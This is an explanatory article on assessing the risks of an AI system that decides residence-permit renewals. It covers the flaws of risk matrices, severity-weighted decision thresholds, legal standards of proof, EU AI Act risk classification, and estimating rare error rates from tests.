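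Under the theorem, a consistent Australian matrix would have to rate a rare, severe harm low, even an irreversible one, because "under 5%" includes one in a billion. Most people who worry about wrongful deportation would rather rate that cell high. They can, but the ratings would then no longer represent expected harm.

### How often a matrix gets the order right

In the three-by-three matrix above, only a pair with one high and one low hazard is certain to be ranked correctly. Five of the nine cells are low and one is high, so if hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, the chance that two randomly chosen hazards form such a pair is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or 12%. According to Cox, typical matrices can compare under 10% of pairs correctly and unambiguously. This is a demanding standard, because many of the other pairs are also ranked correctly, but nobody can tell which ones from the ratings.

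When the more likely hazards tend to be the less severe ones, a matrix can do worse than a coin. Take a two-by-two matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and severity at 50 out of 100. Hazards below both lines are low, hazards above both are high, and the rest are medium. Now suppose the agency has these three hazards:

| Chance | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 7 | Medium |
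| 40% | 40 | 16 | Low |
| 10% | 70 | 7 | Medium |

The hazard with the most expected harm has the lowest rating. Among all hazards whose chance and severity add up to 80, each one rated low has greater expected harm than each one rated medium. The matrix therefore puts all of these pairs in the wrong order, while a coin toss would put half of them in the right order.

These numbers are chosen to produce the worst result, and a weaker link between likelihood and severity would make it less bad. But Eight to Late describes the pattern as quite common, and it fits a permit agency well, since cards often arrive late and wrongful removals are rare.

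### Two permit hazards in the wrong order

The Australian matrix can be tested on two hazards from the permit agency, with the matrix's likelihood bands read as chances per year. The severity bands have to be invented, so here moderate means one wrongful removal, major means 2 to 49, and severe means 50 or more.

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Wrongful removals if it happens | Cell | Rating | Expected removals a year |
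|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden software fault | 1% | 500 | Rare, severe | Medium | 5 |
| Mix-up of two applicants' files | 40% | 2 | Possible, major | High | 0.8 |

An agency that dealt with its high-rated hazards first would address the mix-up before a hazard with six times the expected harm. Weak consistency doesn't rule this out, because it exempts the medium ratings. The agency's five scattered removals a year are also rated high, as almost certain and major, although they have the same expected number of victims as the hidden fault.

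A matrix also requires one severity rating for each hazard, but some hazards have outcomes that differ in severity. If most of the 980 wrongly refused applicants got their permits back within weeks but five were deported, a team could rate wrongful refusal as medium or high. It would be medium (almost certain and minor) if the team used the usual outcome, and high (almost certain and major) if it used the worst one.

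### Range compression and splitting

*Range compression* means that very different risks get the same rating. The rare and severe cell, rated medium, includes both a one-in-100,000 annual chance of removing 50 people and a 4% annual chance of removing 1,000. The first hazard has 0.0005 expected removals a year and the second has 40, which is 80,000 times as many.

An assessor can also lower a rating by splitting a hazard into smaller ones. Suppose five parts of the permit system each have an independent 4% chance a year of developing a fault that causes at least 50 deportations. Assessed together, they have an 18% chance a year of causing at least one such event, which is unlikely and severe, so the rating is high. Listed separately, each is rare and severe, so each rating is medium. The current Australian procedure doesn't prevent this, because it gives the whole project the highest single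 rating, which is still medium.

Splitting a risk into parts can lower its ratings even when nobody intends to cheat. A failure mode and effects analysis routinely splits a system into its functions, and a more thorough team splits it into smaller pieces that each get a lower rating. The remedy is to add up all the causes of the same harm before choosing a cell.

### Inconsistent matrices in print

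Philip Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) examined risk matrices published by oil and gas engineers. According to JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the papers coloured their cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Thomas's earlier thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), reviewed 30 of the society's papers and several standards. This sample shows that trained engineers make these mistakes and that editors publish them, but it is small and comes from one industry, so it can't be used to estimate how often public bodies make them.

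No scientific method exists for choosing the bands, and JPT reports that many engineers use the ones in their company's documents. But a tiny difference in the cut-offs can change the ranking, according to *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Oil IT Journal's report on a talk by Bratvold. In the Australian matrix, a severe harm goes from medium to high when its estimated chance rises from 4.9% to 5%, and few agencies can estimate anything that precisely.

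When assessors number the bands and multiply the scores, the ranking can depend on which end they number from. Suppose that 5 is the worst score, and that a late card scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while a lost document scores 2 and 3. The lost document ranks first, by 6 to 5. If the agency numbers the same bands so that 1 is the worst, the lowest product becomes the most urgent. The late card then scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the lost document 4 × 3 = 12, so the late card ranks first.

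### What the repairs fix

Defenders of matrices don't usually dispute the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that a matrix can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it, but argues that it keeps a workshop focused and starts discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. This is plausible. A row marked "overlooked appeals" might prompt someone from the removal unit to explain how her colleagues read the status field, which nobody else in the room knew. But a plain list of hazards could start the same discussion. A summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that Thomas and his colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, though this doesn't show that matrices fail to improve them.

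One repair is to use the matrix only for screening. In the Australian pilot, any medium or high rating led to a full assessment. Ranking the hidden fault and the mixed-up files in the wrong order then does no harm, because both get a full assessment. Splitting a risk can't hide a major or severe harm either, because those columns contain no low cells. The current tool screens risks in much the same way, and the Digital Transformation Agency says agencies have until 15 December 2026 to apply it to the AI uses it covers.

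Screening can miss a hazard of moderate severity if the assessor splits it into separate causes. Suppose there is an 18% chance each year that the agency wrongly deports one person, and the assessor rates the severity as moderate because only one person is affected. The overall risk rating is medium. If the assessor instead lists five causes with a 4% chance each, each gets a low rating, and the project can skip the full assessment if all its other risks are low too. Screening therefore works for irreversible harm only if the severity table rates ruining one person's life as at least major.

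Another repair is to make each band ten times as wide as the one below it. The permit agency could use yearly chances of 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100%, and removals of 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 people, numbering the bands from 1 to 3 on each scale. The agency can then add the two numbers, because each step on either scale multiplies the expected harm by ten. The hidden fault scores 2 + 3 = 5 and the file mix-up 3 + 1 = 4, which is the right order. The order may still be wrong when two totals differ by one, but when they differ by at least two, the hazard with the higher total always has at least as great an expected harm.

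These logarithmic bands also avoid the ban on high ratings in the bottom row, because the lowest band stops at 0.1% instead of running down to zero. The agency has to decide separately how to treat anything rarer. Range compression remains, but the expected harms within one cell now differ by a factor of 100 at most. If a hazard is split into ten equal causes, each still scores one step lower than the whole hazard.

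The most direct way to fix a risk matrix for irreversible harm is to never let it rate such harm below high. The Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix* does this for its worst severity band, so even a rare, critical risk is rated high and goes to senior managers for review every quarter. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, suggests giving the worst severity band top priority whatever the probability, because such events otherwise tend to "fall off" the grid.

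Under this rule, splitting no longer lowers the rating, and the hidden fault is rated high, like the file mix-up. The rule breaks weak consistency, but an agency that adopts it has already decided that expected harm is the wrong measure for such cases. A more practical problem is that everything in the column gets the same rating, whether the chance of a wrongful deportation is one in ten million or one in three. Officials working without AI also sometimes deport the wrong person, so their work is rated high too, and the rule can't help the agency choose between them and the system. The rule is useful for referring a case to someone senior, who then needs actual numbers.

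In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) recommends starting with a simple quantitative model that managers then review. An assessor who ticks "rare" has already claimed that the chance is under 5%. Writing "between 0.5% and 4%, 500 people" takes no more knowledge than that, and it lets a reviewer see what the assessor believed. This answers the usual objection that the agency doesn't have the numbers, though writing down a bad guess doesn't improve it.

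### Replacing likelihood with something else

Some matrices drop likelihood altogether. Krafft, Zweig and König replace it with a person's dependence on the decision. Someone refused a loan can often try another bank, but a permit holder can't apply to a different state for permission to stay where she lives. An agency can judge this dependence before launch without knowing any error rates, and the answer is unlikely to change when it updates the software.

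Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the system's influence on the decision, with a grid they adapt from an engineering standard for medical devices:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

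The rating determines how closely people must supervise the system. In the examples, bank loan approval is rated high, so a loan officer keeps the final decision. Software that predicts which students will drop out is rated medium-high, so counsellors check its predictions before acting. Appointment scheduling in a clinic is rated low to medium, so people only monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

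A permit system that refused applications on its own would have high influence and high consequence, so an official would have to take over the final decision. If the agency then argued that the system only advised the official, its influence would fall to medium and the rating to medium-high. The lower rating is fair only if officials don't rubber-stamp the system's proposals. The agency could check this by recording how often officials depart from the proposals, though frequent agreement might also mean that the proposals are good.

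Kandikatla and Radeljić define consequence by the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time, so an assessor who has no idea how often the system wrongly refuses people still has to guess the probability. They also give no rule for combining the three factors.

Both alternatives are easier to use for sorting whole systems than for sorting hazards. The hidden fault and the file mix-up belong to the same permit system and affect people who depend equally on that system, so neither dependence nor influence shows which to fix first. Because the ratings in such a matrix aren't meant to follow expected harm, Cox's theorem can't be used to show that they are wrong, and nobody can prove that they are in the right order.

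In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) offer another way to do without a likelihood axis. They rank kinds of harm by how severity ratings are distributed across incidents in a public database of AI failures and controversies, using only the order of the ratings. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated. They support the measure partly by showing that it correlates strongly with an older index, but they also say that each is a linear transformation of the other when applied to the same rankings, which guarantees a strong correlation. The method also misses incidents that nobody reports, such as when the agency wrongly deports a permit holder who never finds a lawyer or a journalist.

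## Decision thresholds weighted by severity

A risk matrix ranks hazards, but an agency also has to decide individual cases. Suppose the permit system estimates that an applicant is 96% likely to be ineligible. The agency would refuse her only if that probability exceeded its decision threshold, which it can calculate using decision theory from the harms of wrongly refusing and wrongly granting a permit.

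### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that the applicant is ineligible, *C*₁ the harm from a wrongful refusal and *C*₂ the harm from a missed case. Both include every kind of harm, financial or otherwise, and measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one.

If the agency refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. If it renews the permit, its expected loss is *pC*₂. Refusing has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*C*₁ < *pC*₂, which rearranges to

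*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

With costs of 100 and 5, the threshold is 100/105, or 95.2%. The applicant at 96% is just above it, since refusing her has an expected loss of 4, compared with 4.8 for renewing her permit. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should refuse above 50%, while a ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of 91% and a hundred to one gives 99%.

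The figure of 100 is an average over very different outcomes. Of the permit agency's 980 wrongful refusals a year, about five end in deportation. If a wrongful deportation counts as 10,000 and each of the other 975 refusals counts as 49, the average is about 100. But for an applicant whom the agency would certainly deport after a refusal, the threshold is 10,000/10,005, or 99.95%. If the agency required a separate decision before a refusal could lead to deportation, *C*₁ would fall to 49 and the threshold to 91%. An agency can therefore act on weaker evidence when it can repair its mistakes, and a single threshold for everyone is far too low for people who face deportation.

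### Referral to an official

Now suppose the agency can refer a case to an official who never makes mistakes, at a cost of 1. Refusing outright is better than referring only if (1 − *p*) × 100 < 1, so *p* must be above 99%. Renewing outright is better than referring only if 5*p* < 1, so *p* must be below 20%. The agency should refer every case in between, including the applicant at 96%.

Real officials make mistakes, at rates that experiments would have to measure. If they wrongly refuse a share *a* of the eligible people referred to them and miss a share *m* of the ineligible ones, the expected loss from referral is 1 + 100*a*(1 − *p*) + 5*mp*. With *a* at 5% and *m* at 10%, the agency should refuse when *p* is above 98.4%, renew when it is below 63% and refer the rest. The lower limit moves much further than the upper one because referring an eligible person exposes them to a new chance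 of wrongful refusal.

The annual totals for the permit agency show how much this matters:

| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Missed cases | Files reviewed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System refuses alone | 980 | 50 | 0 | 98,250 |
| Agency approves everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Errorless officials review all proposed refusals | 0 | 50 | 1,930 | 2,180 |
| Fallible officials review them | 49 | 145 | 1,930 | 7,555 |

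With these severity weights, letting the system refuse applicants without human review is nearly 20 times as bad as approving everyone. Even referring applicants to fairly careful officials is worse than approving everyone, because those referred are on average only 49% likely to be ineligible. The agency could improve on this by referring only applicants who are more than 63% likely to be ineligible, provided the system gives a probability for each applicant rather than just a yes or no.

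If *a* and *m* add up to 79% or more, referral is not worthwhile at any probability. For example, an official who approves every proposed refusal has an *a* of 100% and an *m* of zero, so sending her the file adds 1 to the expected loss without changing the decision.

### The value of waiting

Sometimes no official can settle a case immediately. Suppose the 96% applicant's eligibility depends on payroll records that her bankrupt employer might release next month. Refusing her now still has an expected loss of 4. The agency could instead extend her permit for a month, which adds a loss of 0.5 for the extra work, her month of uncertainty and the chance that an ineligible person stays longer. If there is an even chance that the records arrive and reveal the truth, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.5.

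Waiting is the better choice only because refusal is irreversible. If the agency could refuse her now and undo all the harm when the records arrived, refusing would have an expected loss of 2, and there would be no reason to accept a loss of 0.5 for a delay.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about natural land, and the economist Claude Henry made it about investment the same year. A developer can put off building in a valley until next year but can't restore the valley after building. Keeping the choice open is therefore valuable in itself, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. According to a reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, Arrow and Fisher concluded that land should be developed more slowly when its future value is uncertain. Later economists asked whether this still holds for investments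 that can vary in size, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most had recognised, though not always. A refusal is all or nothing, so this complication doesn't apply to it.

Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of learning the truth, multiplied by the loss from the best immediate decision, exceeds the loss from waiting. For this applicant, a 12.5% chance would be enough. If each further month adds another 0.5 to the loss from waiting, the agency should stop waiting roughly when the chance of an answer in the coming month falls below 12.5%.

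The rule also shows when a delay is useless. In the case of the undelivered notice, the agency waited 28 days for an appeal from someone who didn't know she had been refused, so it had almost no chance of learning anything. A value of 0.5 for the harm of waiting is plausible only if the applicant keeps her job and her right to stay in the meantime. For an asylum applicant who waits for years without either, the harm could easily exceed 4.

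### Standards of proof

Lawyers have argued about the threshold formula since 1968, when the law professor John Kaplan proposed it for trials. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* derives it from the harm of convicting an innocent person and the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two are equally bad, any probability over 50% is enough, which is the usual standard in civil cases.

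Some civil cases require stronger proof. Kaplan gave the examples of fraud and denaturalisation, where American courts ask for "clear and convincing" evidence, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*. Losing a residence permit is more like denaturalisation than like losing a dispute over a debt. Australian courts have a similar principle from *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, a 1938 divorce case in which one of the judges, Dixon, held that the seriousness of a finding's consequences must affect whether a court is satisfied that the fact is proved.

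Ligertwood also shows how the formula can go wrong. In one example, a district has had many burglaries, and the accused is unemployed, has a bad character and has no family responsibilities. A jury might decide that convicting him would do little harm even if he were innocent, while acquitting the real burglar would do a great deal. Under the formula, they could then convict him on slight evidence. Ligertwood objects that criminal law has never allowed this. A permit agency that set a separate *C*₁ for each applicant could likewise rule on slight evidence against a single man with no job.

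The remedy is to set the threshold for each class of cases in advance. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) quotes the US Supreme Court's view that the standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance". An agency can still set one threshold for refusals that lead to removal and another for those that don't, as long as it doesn't lower either because a particular applicant seems to have little to lose.

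The article also explains that a threshold alone doesn't determine the ratio between the two kinds of error. That ratio also depends on the base rate and on how well the decision-maker separates the two groups, such as guilty and innocent defendants. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many people wrongly assume that a 91% threshold will produce errors in that ratio. Suppose the permit system gives each of 1,031 applicants a 96% chance of being ineligible, and 990 of them are. If it misses only ten other ineligible applicants, the agency makes 41 wrongful refusals and ten missed cases. It makes about four times as many wrongful refusals as missed cases, even though it considers a wrongful refusal twenty times worse. Refusing these applicants is still right by the agency's own costs,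 since approving all 1,000 ineligible people would cost 5,000 and the refusals bring the total down to about 4,150. A public promise of "twenty missed cases for every wrongful refusal" would therefore be a different policy from a 95.2% threshold.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts weigh similar quantities when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone before ending a benefit. In 1972 the authorities ended Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that they should have given him a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected his claim and named three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake (along with the probable value of extra safeguards), and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of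 those safeguards.

The factors correspond closely to the referral rule, although Powell did no arithmetic. An extra hearing is worthwhile if the harm of a wrongful decision, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, exceeds the hearing's cost. The parties disagreed about the error rate, offering figures from 3.3% of all decisions reversed to 58.6% of those appealed at one stage. If a hearing costs 1 and prevents every error, and a wrongful termination does 100 units of harm on the same scale, the hearing is worthwhile at either rate. If the harm is only 20, the hearing is worth 0.66 at the low rate and 11.7 at the high one, so it is worthwhile only at the high rate.

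Powell considered the reversal rates relevant but not decisive, because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. He gave more attention to severity, noting that a successful claimant would receive the missed payments and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people could lose the means to live while they waited.

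But Powell conceded that a final decision took more than a year. According to Justice Brennan's dissent, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, so the parents and children slept in one bed. Brennan seems right about anyone without savings, so *C*₁ should include the harm people suffer while they wait.

### Rival ways to combine probability and severity

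Minimising expected loss is only one way to combine the two. Suppose the permit agency has reduced the chance of its hidden software fault from 1% to 0.01% a year, but the fault would still deport 500 people. That is 0.05 expected removals a year, or an expected loss of 500. A further repair would eliminate the fault and cost 1,000 a year. Four approaches treat it differently:

| Approach | Question it poses | Does it require the repair? |
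|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Does the repair prevent more harm than it costs? | No, 500 is less than 1,000 |
| Annual cap of one wrongful removal | Does the fault push expected removals above one? | No, it adds only 0.05 |
| Tolerability bands | Is the cost grossly out of proportion to the harm prevented? | Yes, if "grossly" means more than three times |
| Severity first | Is the harm severe enough for a full assessment? | It requires the assessment, which then decides |

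A cap on wrongful irreversible decisions is easy to explain to the public and doesn't require an estimate of the harm from a missed case. It also requires a lower chance of error per decision as the agency makes more decisions. To be 95% sure of deporting nobody wrongly in a year of 50,000 renewals, the agency must reduce the chance of a wrongful deportation to about one in a million per renewal, a hundredth of its present rate.

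However, the agency can meet a cap by approving everyone, and five regional offices with a cap of one each can deport five people between them. The original fault has a 1% annual chance, so it would leave the annual count unchanged in 99 years out of 100. The agency should therefore apply the cap to both expected and observed removals, with some room for error. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise building a margin of safety into thresholds because risk estimates are uncertain. Their advice is about the most capable general-purpose models, but it applies to a permit agency too.

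Tolerability bands come from British safety law, where the principle is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, describe three bands. People may run an *intolerable* risk only in extraordinary circumstances. They may run a *tolerable* risk if they have taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce it. A *broadly acceptable* risk needs only good practice. For a tolerable risk, the usual test is to keep reducing it until the further sacrifice is "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction gained.

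This favours the people at risk, because a safeguard isn't ruled out merely because it costs more than it saves. If "grossly" means more than three times, the effect is the same as tripling *C*₁ when choosing safeguards. Tripling it in the decision formula as well would raise the threshold from 95.2% to 98.4%. Novelli and colleagues admit that "reasonably practicable" can be hard to define. Someone also has to set the boundaries between the bands, for example by deciding how many wrongful deportations a year are intolerable.

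### Severity first and "risk hacking"

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, August 2026) argues that European law already leans towards putting severity first. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't say how to combine them. If regulators multiplied the two, a system with an extreme but very unlikely harm could end up in the lowest risk class. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk.

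Under a severity-first approach, a regulator rates severity, sets aside the systems below a chosen level, and estimates probability only for the rest. A regulator who began with probability would discard rare catastrophes before considering their severity. As evidence, Gasiola and colleagues point to practices that the Act bans for their severity, regardless of how often harm would follow, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places. Probability comes second, when a provider argues that a listed high-risk use poses no significant risk in its particular case.

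They combine this with a balancing analysis. A regulator considers the expected risk without any intervention, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much a rule would reduce the risk, and what the rule would cost providers, deployers and regulators. It then picks the lowest risk class that keeps the balance acceptable. This explains the Act's exceptions. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion is the same.

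The case for assessing severity first rests on an interpretation of a legal text and has not been tested on a real system, and the Act's exceptions can also fit a cost-benefit reading. Still, the approach suits an agency that knows how a wrongful refusal affects people but not how often its new system will make one. The agency can use it to decide where to focus its estimation effort, but still needs a threshold or a cap at the second step because the approach doesn't specify how low the probability has to be.

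*Risk hacking* is their name for choosing whichever definition or measurement puts a system in a lower risk class. The Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies and public bodies that would bear the stricter duties. The permit agency, for example, could report the chance of harm per interaction (0.01%) instead of per year (99.3%). It could also collect very little data, observe no harm, and use the observed frequency to estimate the probability as zero. If the true rate were one wrongful removal in 10,000 renewals, a test on 1,000 files would find none nine times out of ten.

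Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating the probability under several definitions. This would expose manipulation of the unit, because both figures would appear side by side. It would be less effective against hacking severity. An agency might describe its permit system as producing "administrative refusals" and leave deportation to the removal unit's own assessment, so that neither document covers the whole path from refusal to deportation. A hazard analysis that includes the removal unit protects better against this.

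### Rights without a common unit

When the European Commission assessed the AI Act's likely effects, it said that the impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Given that, equating one wrongful deportation with 10,000 file reviews can seem absurd or offensive.

Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make such comparisons. Courts award damages for violations of rights, including €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Judges also decide which right prevails when two conflict, and a series of such rulings reveals a ranking of rights without any unit of measurement.

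An agency needs at least a rough ratio of severity, not just a ranking, to set a useful threshold. If it knows only that a wrongful refusal is worse than a missed case, it can only place the threshold above 50%. Knowing that the refusal is more than ten times worse raises that minimum to about 91%. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) avoids numbers. It proposes that assessors work through scenarios from the general to the specific and set out which right takes priority in each, with room to revise the answer when new facts come up. This could work well for deciding whether to use a permit system at all, but it gives an agency no way to choose between a cut-off of 90% and one of 99%.

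An agency that doesn't name a ratio still implies one through its decisions. If it lets the permit system refuse all 1,930 applicants, it accepts 980 wrongful refusals to catch 950 ineligible people. Under the formula, this is justified only if a wrongful refusal is slightly less harmful than a missed case. Few ministers would defend that position in public, so the agency has good reason to work out the ratio.

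Some people regard rights as limits that no benefit can outweigh, and Gasiola and colleagues accept this for the core of a right. Expressing such a limit as an infinite *C*₁ would put the threshold at 100%. Human officials make mistakes too, so neither they nor an AI system could refuse anyone. The limit works better as a procedural rule, such as requiring a hearing before any removal.

### Who sets the costs

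An agency with a backlog has a motive to exaggerate the harm of missed cases. Raising *C*₂ from 5 to 50 lowers the threshold from 95.2% to 67%, and nobody outside the agency would notice unless it published the figures. Courts may not correct this, since Powell gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the *Eldridge* test for focusing on technique instead of identifying the values that due process protects. The same criticism applies to an agency that calculates its threshold to a decimal place without justifying the 100 and the 5 used to calculate it.

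One safeguard is to have someone else choose the ratio. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe wrote that if anyone used a model like Kaplan's, one would expect it to be a lawmaker setting standards for the whole system, although he thought that the usefulness of mathematical methods in law was greatly exaggerated and that they conflict with other important values. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2018) collects the ratios that judges have endorsed in federal courts and all fifty American states, and urges courts to give jurors a number. Courts may avoid numbers because they are uncomfortable. Kaplan noted that a 99.5% standard would amount to telling jurors to accept one wrongful conviction in 200.

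An agency should also test whether disagreement about the relative severity of errors changes the decision. People whose severity ratios range from ten to one to a hundred to one can still agree that the permit system may not refuse all 1,930 applicants on its own.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

The formula works only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that 96% of the applicants with a score of 96% are ineligible. If only 90% of them are, the expected loss per applicant is 10 for refusing the permit renewal and 4.5 for granting it, so the rule leads to the more harmful decision. An agency that suspects its scores are up to four percentage points too high could require a score above 99.2%.

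A margin like that doesn't help if the score is right on average but its errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,000 applicants score 96% and 960 of them are ineligible, as the score implies. Fifty of the 1,000 work for employers whose filings the system reads badly, and only 20 of those 50 are ineligible. Refusing all 50 does 3,000 units of harm, against 100 for renewing their permits. The agency would have to check calibration separately for such groups, and small groups provide few cases to check. Until it has that evidence, it should use the score to sort files for officials, not as the *p* in the formula.

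### When both errors are irreversible

A rule against taking any chances with irreversible harm seems to suit an immigration agency, which can usually revoke a residence permit later but can't always bring back someone it deported. In child protection, wrongly removing a child and wrongly leaving one at home can both cause irreversible harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance when every option carries serious risks, because it forbids them all.

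If leaving an endangered child at home has a severity of 1,000 and wrongly taking a safe child into care has a severity of 200, the threshold formula supports care when the chance of danger is above 200/1,200, or about 17%. But a social worker may know only that the chance is between 5% and 60%. Because the threshold lies inside that range, the formula can't determine whether to take the child into care.

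It can help to look for an option that keeps both mistakes repairable. Suppose a week of daily visits carries a loss of 20, protects nine out of ten endangered children, and shows by the end whether the child is in danger. If the probability of danger is *q*, the expected loss is 20 + 100*q* for the visits, 1,000*q* for leaving the child at home without visits, and 200(1 − *q*) for taking the child into care. The visits are the best choice whenever *q* is between about 2% and 60%, so the social worker can act without a better estimate. If the visits protected only half of the endangered children, they would be the best choice only up to about 26%, and the agency would again have to find out how likely the danger was.

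## Estimating error probabilities when base rates are unknown

A real agency wouldn't know that 2% of its applicants are ineligible, or that its system wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. It has to estimate both figures from tests before launch and, after launch, from the mistakes that come to light.

### Tests that find no errors

Some errors are easy to measure. If the agency runs the files of 3,000 eligible applicants through the permit system, the system will wrongly refuse about 60, which is enough for a fair estimate of the error rate. Worse errors tend to be rarer. For example, the system might mix up two applicants' files, which can happen in any renewal and can lead to the wrong person being deported. The agency could check 3,000 test renewals and find no mix-ups.

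The true rate may still be above zero. If each renewal has an independent chance *p* of a mix-up, the chance of a clean test on *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the test. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives in the same way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

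With 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, or up to 50 mix-ups in 50,000 annual renewals. To lower it to one mix-up a year, the agency needs 150,000 clean tests, which is three years' worth of renewals, and someone has to check every one. The bound applies to the expected number of mix-ups. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) warns against reading it as a limit on how many events will occur in a future run. If the expected number is one a year, the agency will still have two or more mix-ups in 26% of years.

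One mix-up in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 79 a year. The agency would then repair the software, but it couldn't delete the error and keep the other 2,999 results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards gives confidence that it hasn't.

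A test that finds no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare enough, because a bad system would usually pass it too. The risk matrix uses a 40% yearly chance of a mix-up, or about one in 100,000 per renewal. A system with that error rate would pass a test of 3,000 renewals 97% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about safety tests of AI models with 520 prompts. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, such a test finds none 59% of the time, and if the rate is half that, 77% of the time. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the higher one still has a 44% chance of being the true rate after a clean test. But a model with a harm rate of 1% would pass only about once in 190 attempts, so a clean test is strong evidence that harmful answers are not that common.

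Kaur, who works for a security company, recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply, rather than ever larger tests. If a procedure triggers the failure in 90% of trials on an unsafe system and 10% on a safe one, a single clean trial gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. The permit agency could create test renewals for pairs of applicants who share a name and date of birth. A clean result would be good evidence that the system keeps their files separate, but the agency couldn't derive a yearly rate from it without also knowing how often such pairs apply.

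The number of tests can also be misleading. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results at or near zero and found that one such result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task. If the permit agency runs 300 files ten times each, and the outcome depends only on the file, it has 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%. The bound also assumes that the checkers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they accept that there was none. If the agency's checkers notice only half of mix-ups, the bound for 3,000 clean tests doubles to 0.2%.

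### Adding prior beliefs

The expected losses in the threshold formula require a best estimate of the error rate rather than an upper bound. Bayesian inference provides one by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible error rates before the test, and updating it with the results.

A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* tests without a mix-up, the mean estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which for 3,000 tests is 0.033%, or about 17 mix-ups a year. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when the rate is unknown, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The mean estimate from the same tests is then 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is about half as large, at 0.017% or about eight mix-ups a year.

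That difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the agency has to choose between two systems:

| System | Mix-ups found | 95% upper bound | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 3,000 tests | 0.100% | 0.033% | 0.017% |
| B | 6 in 30,000 tests | 0.039% | 0.023% | 0.022% |

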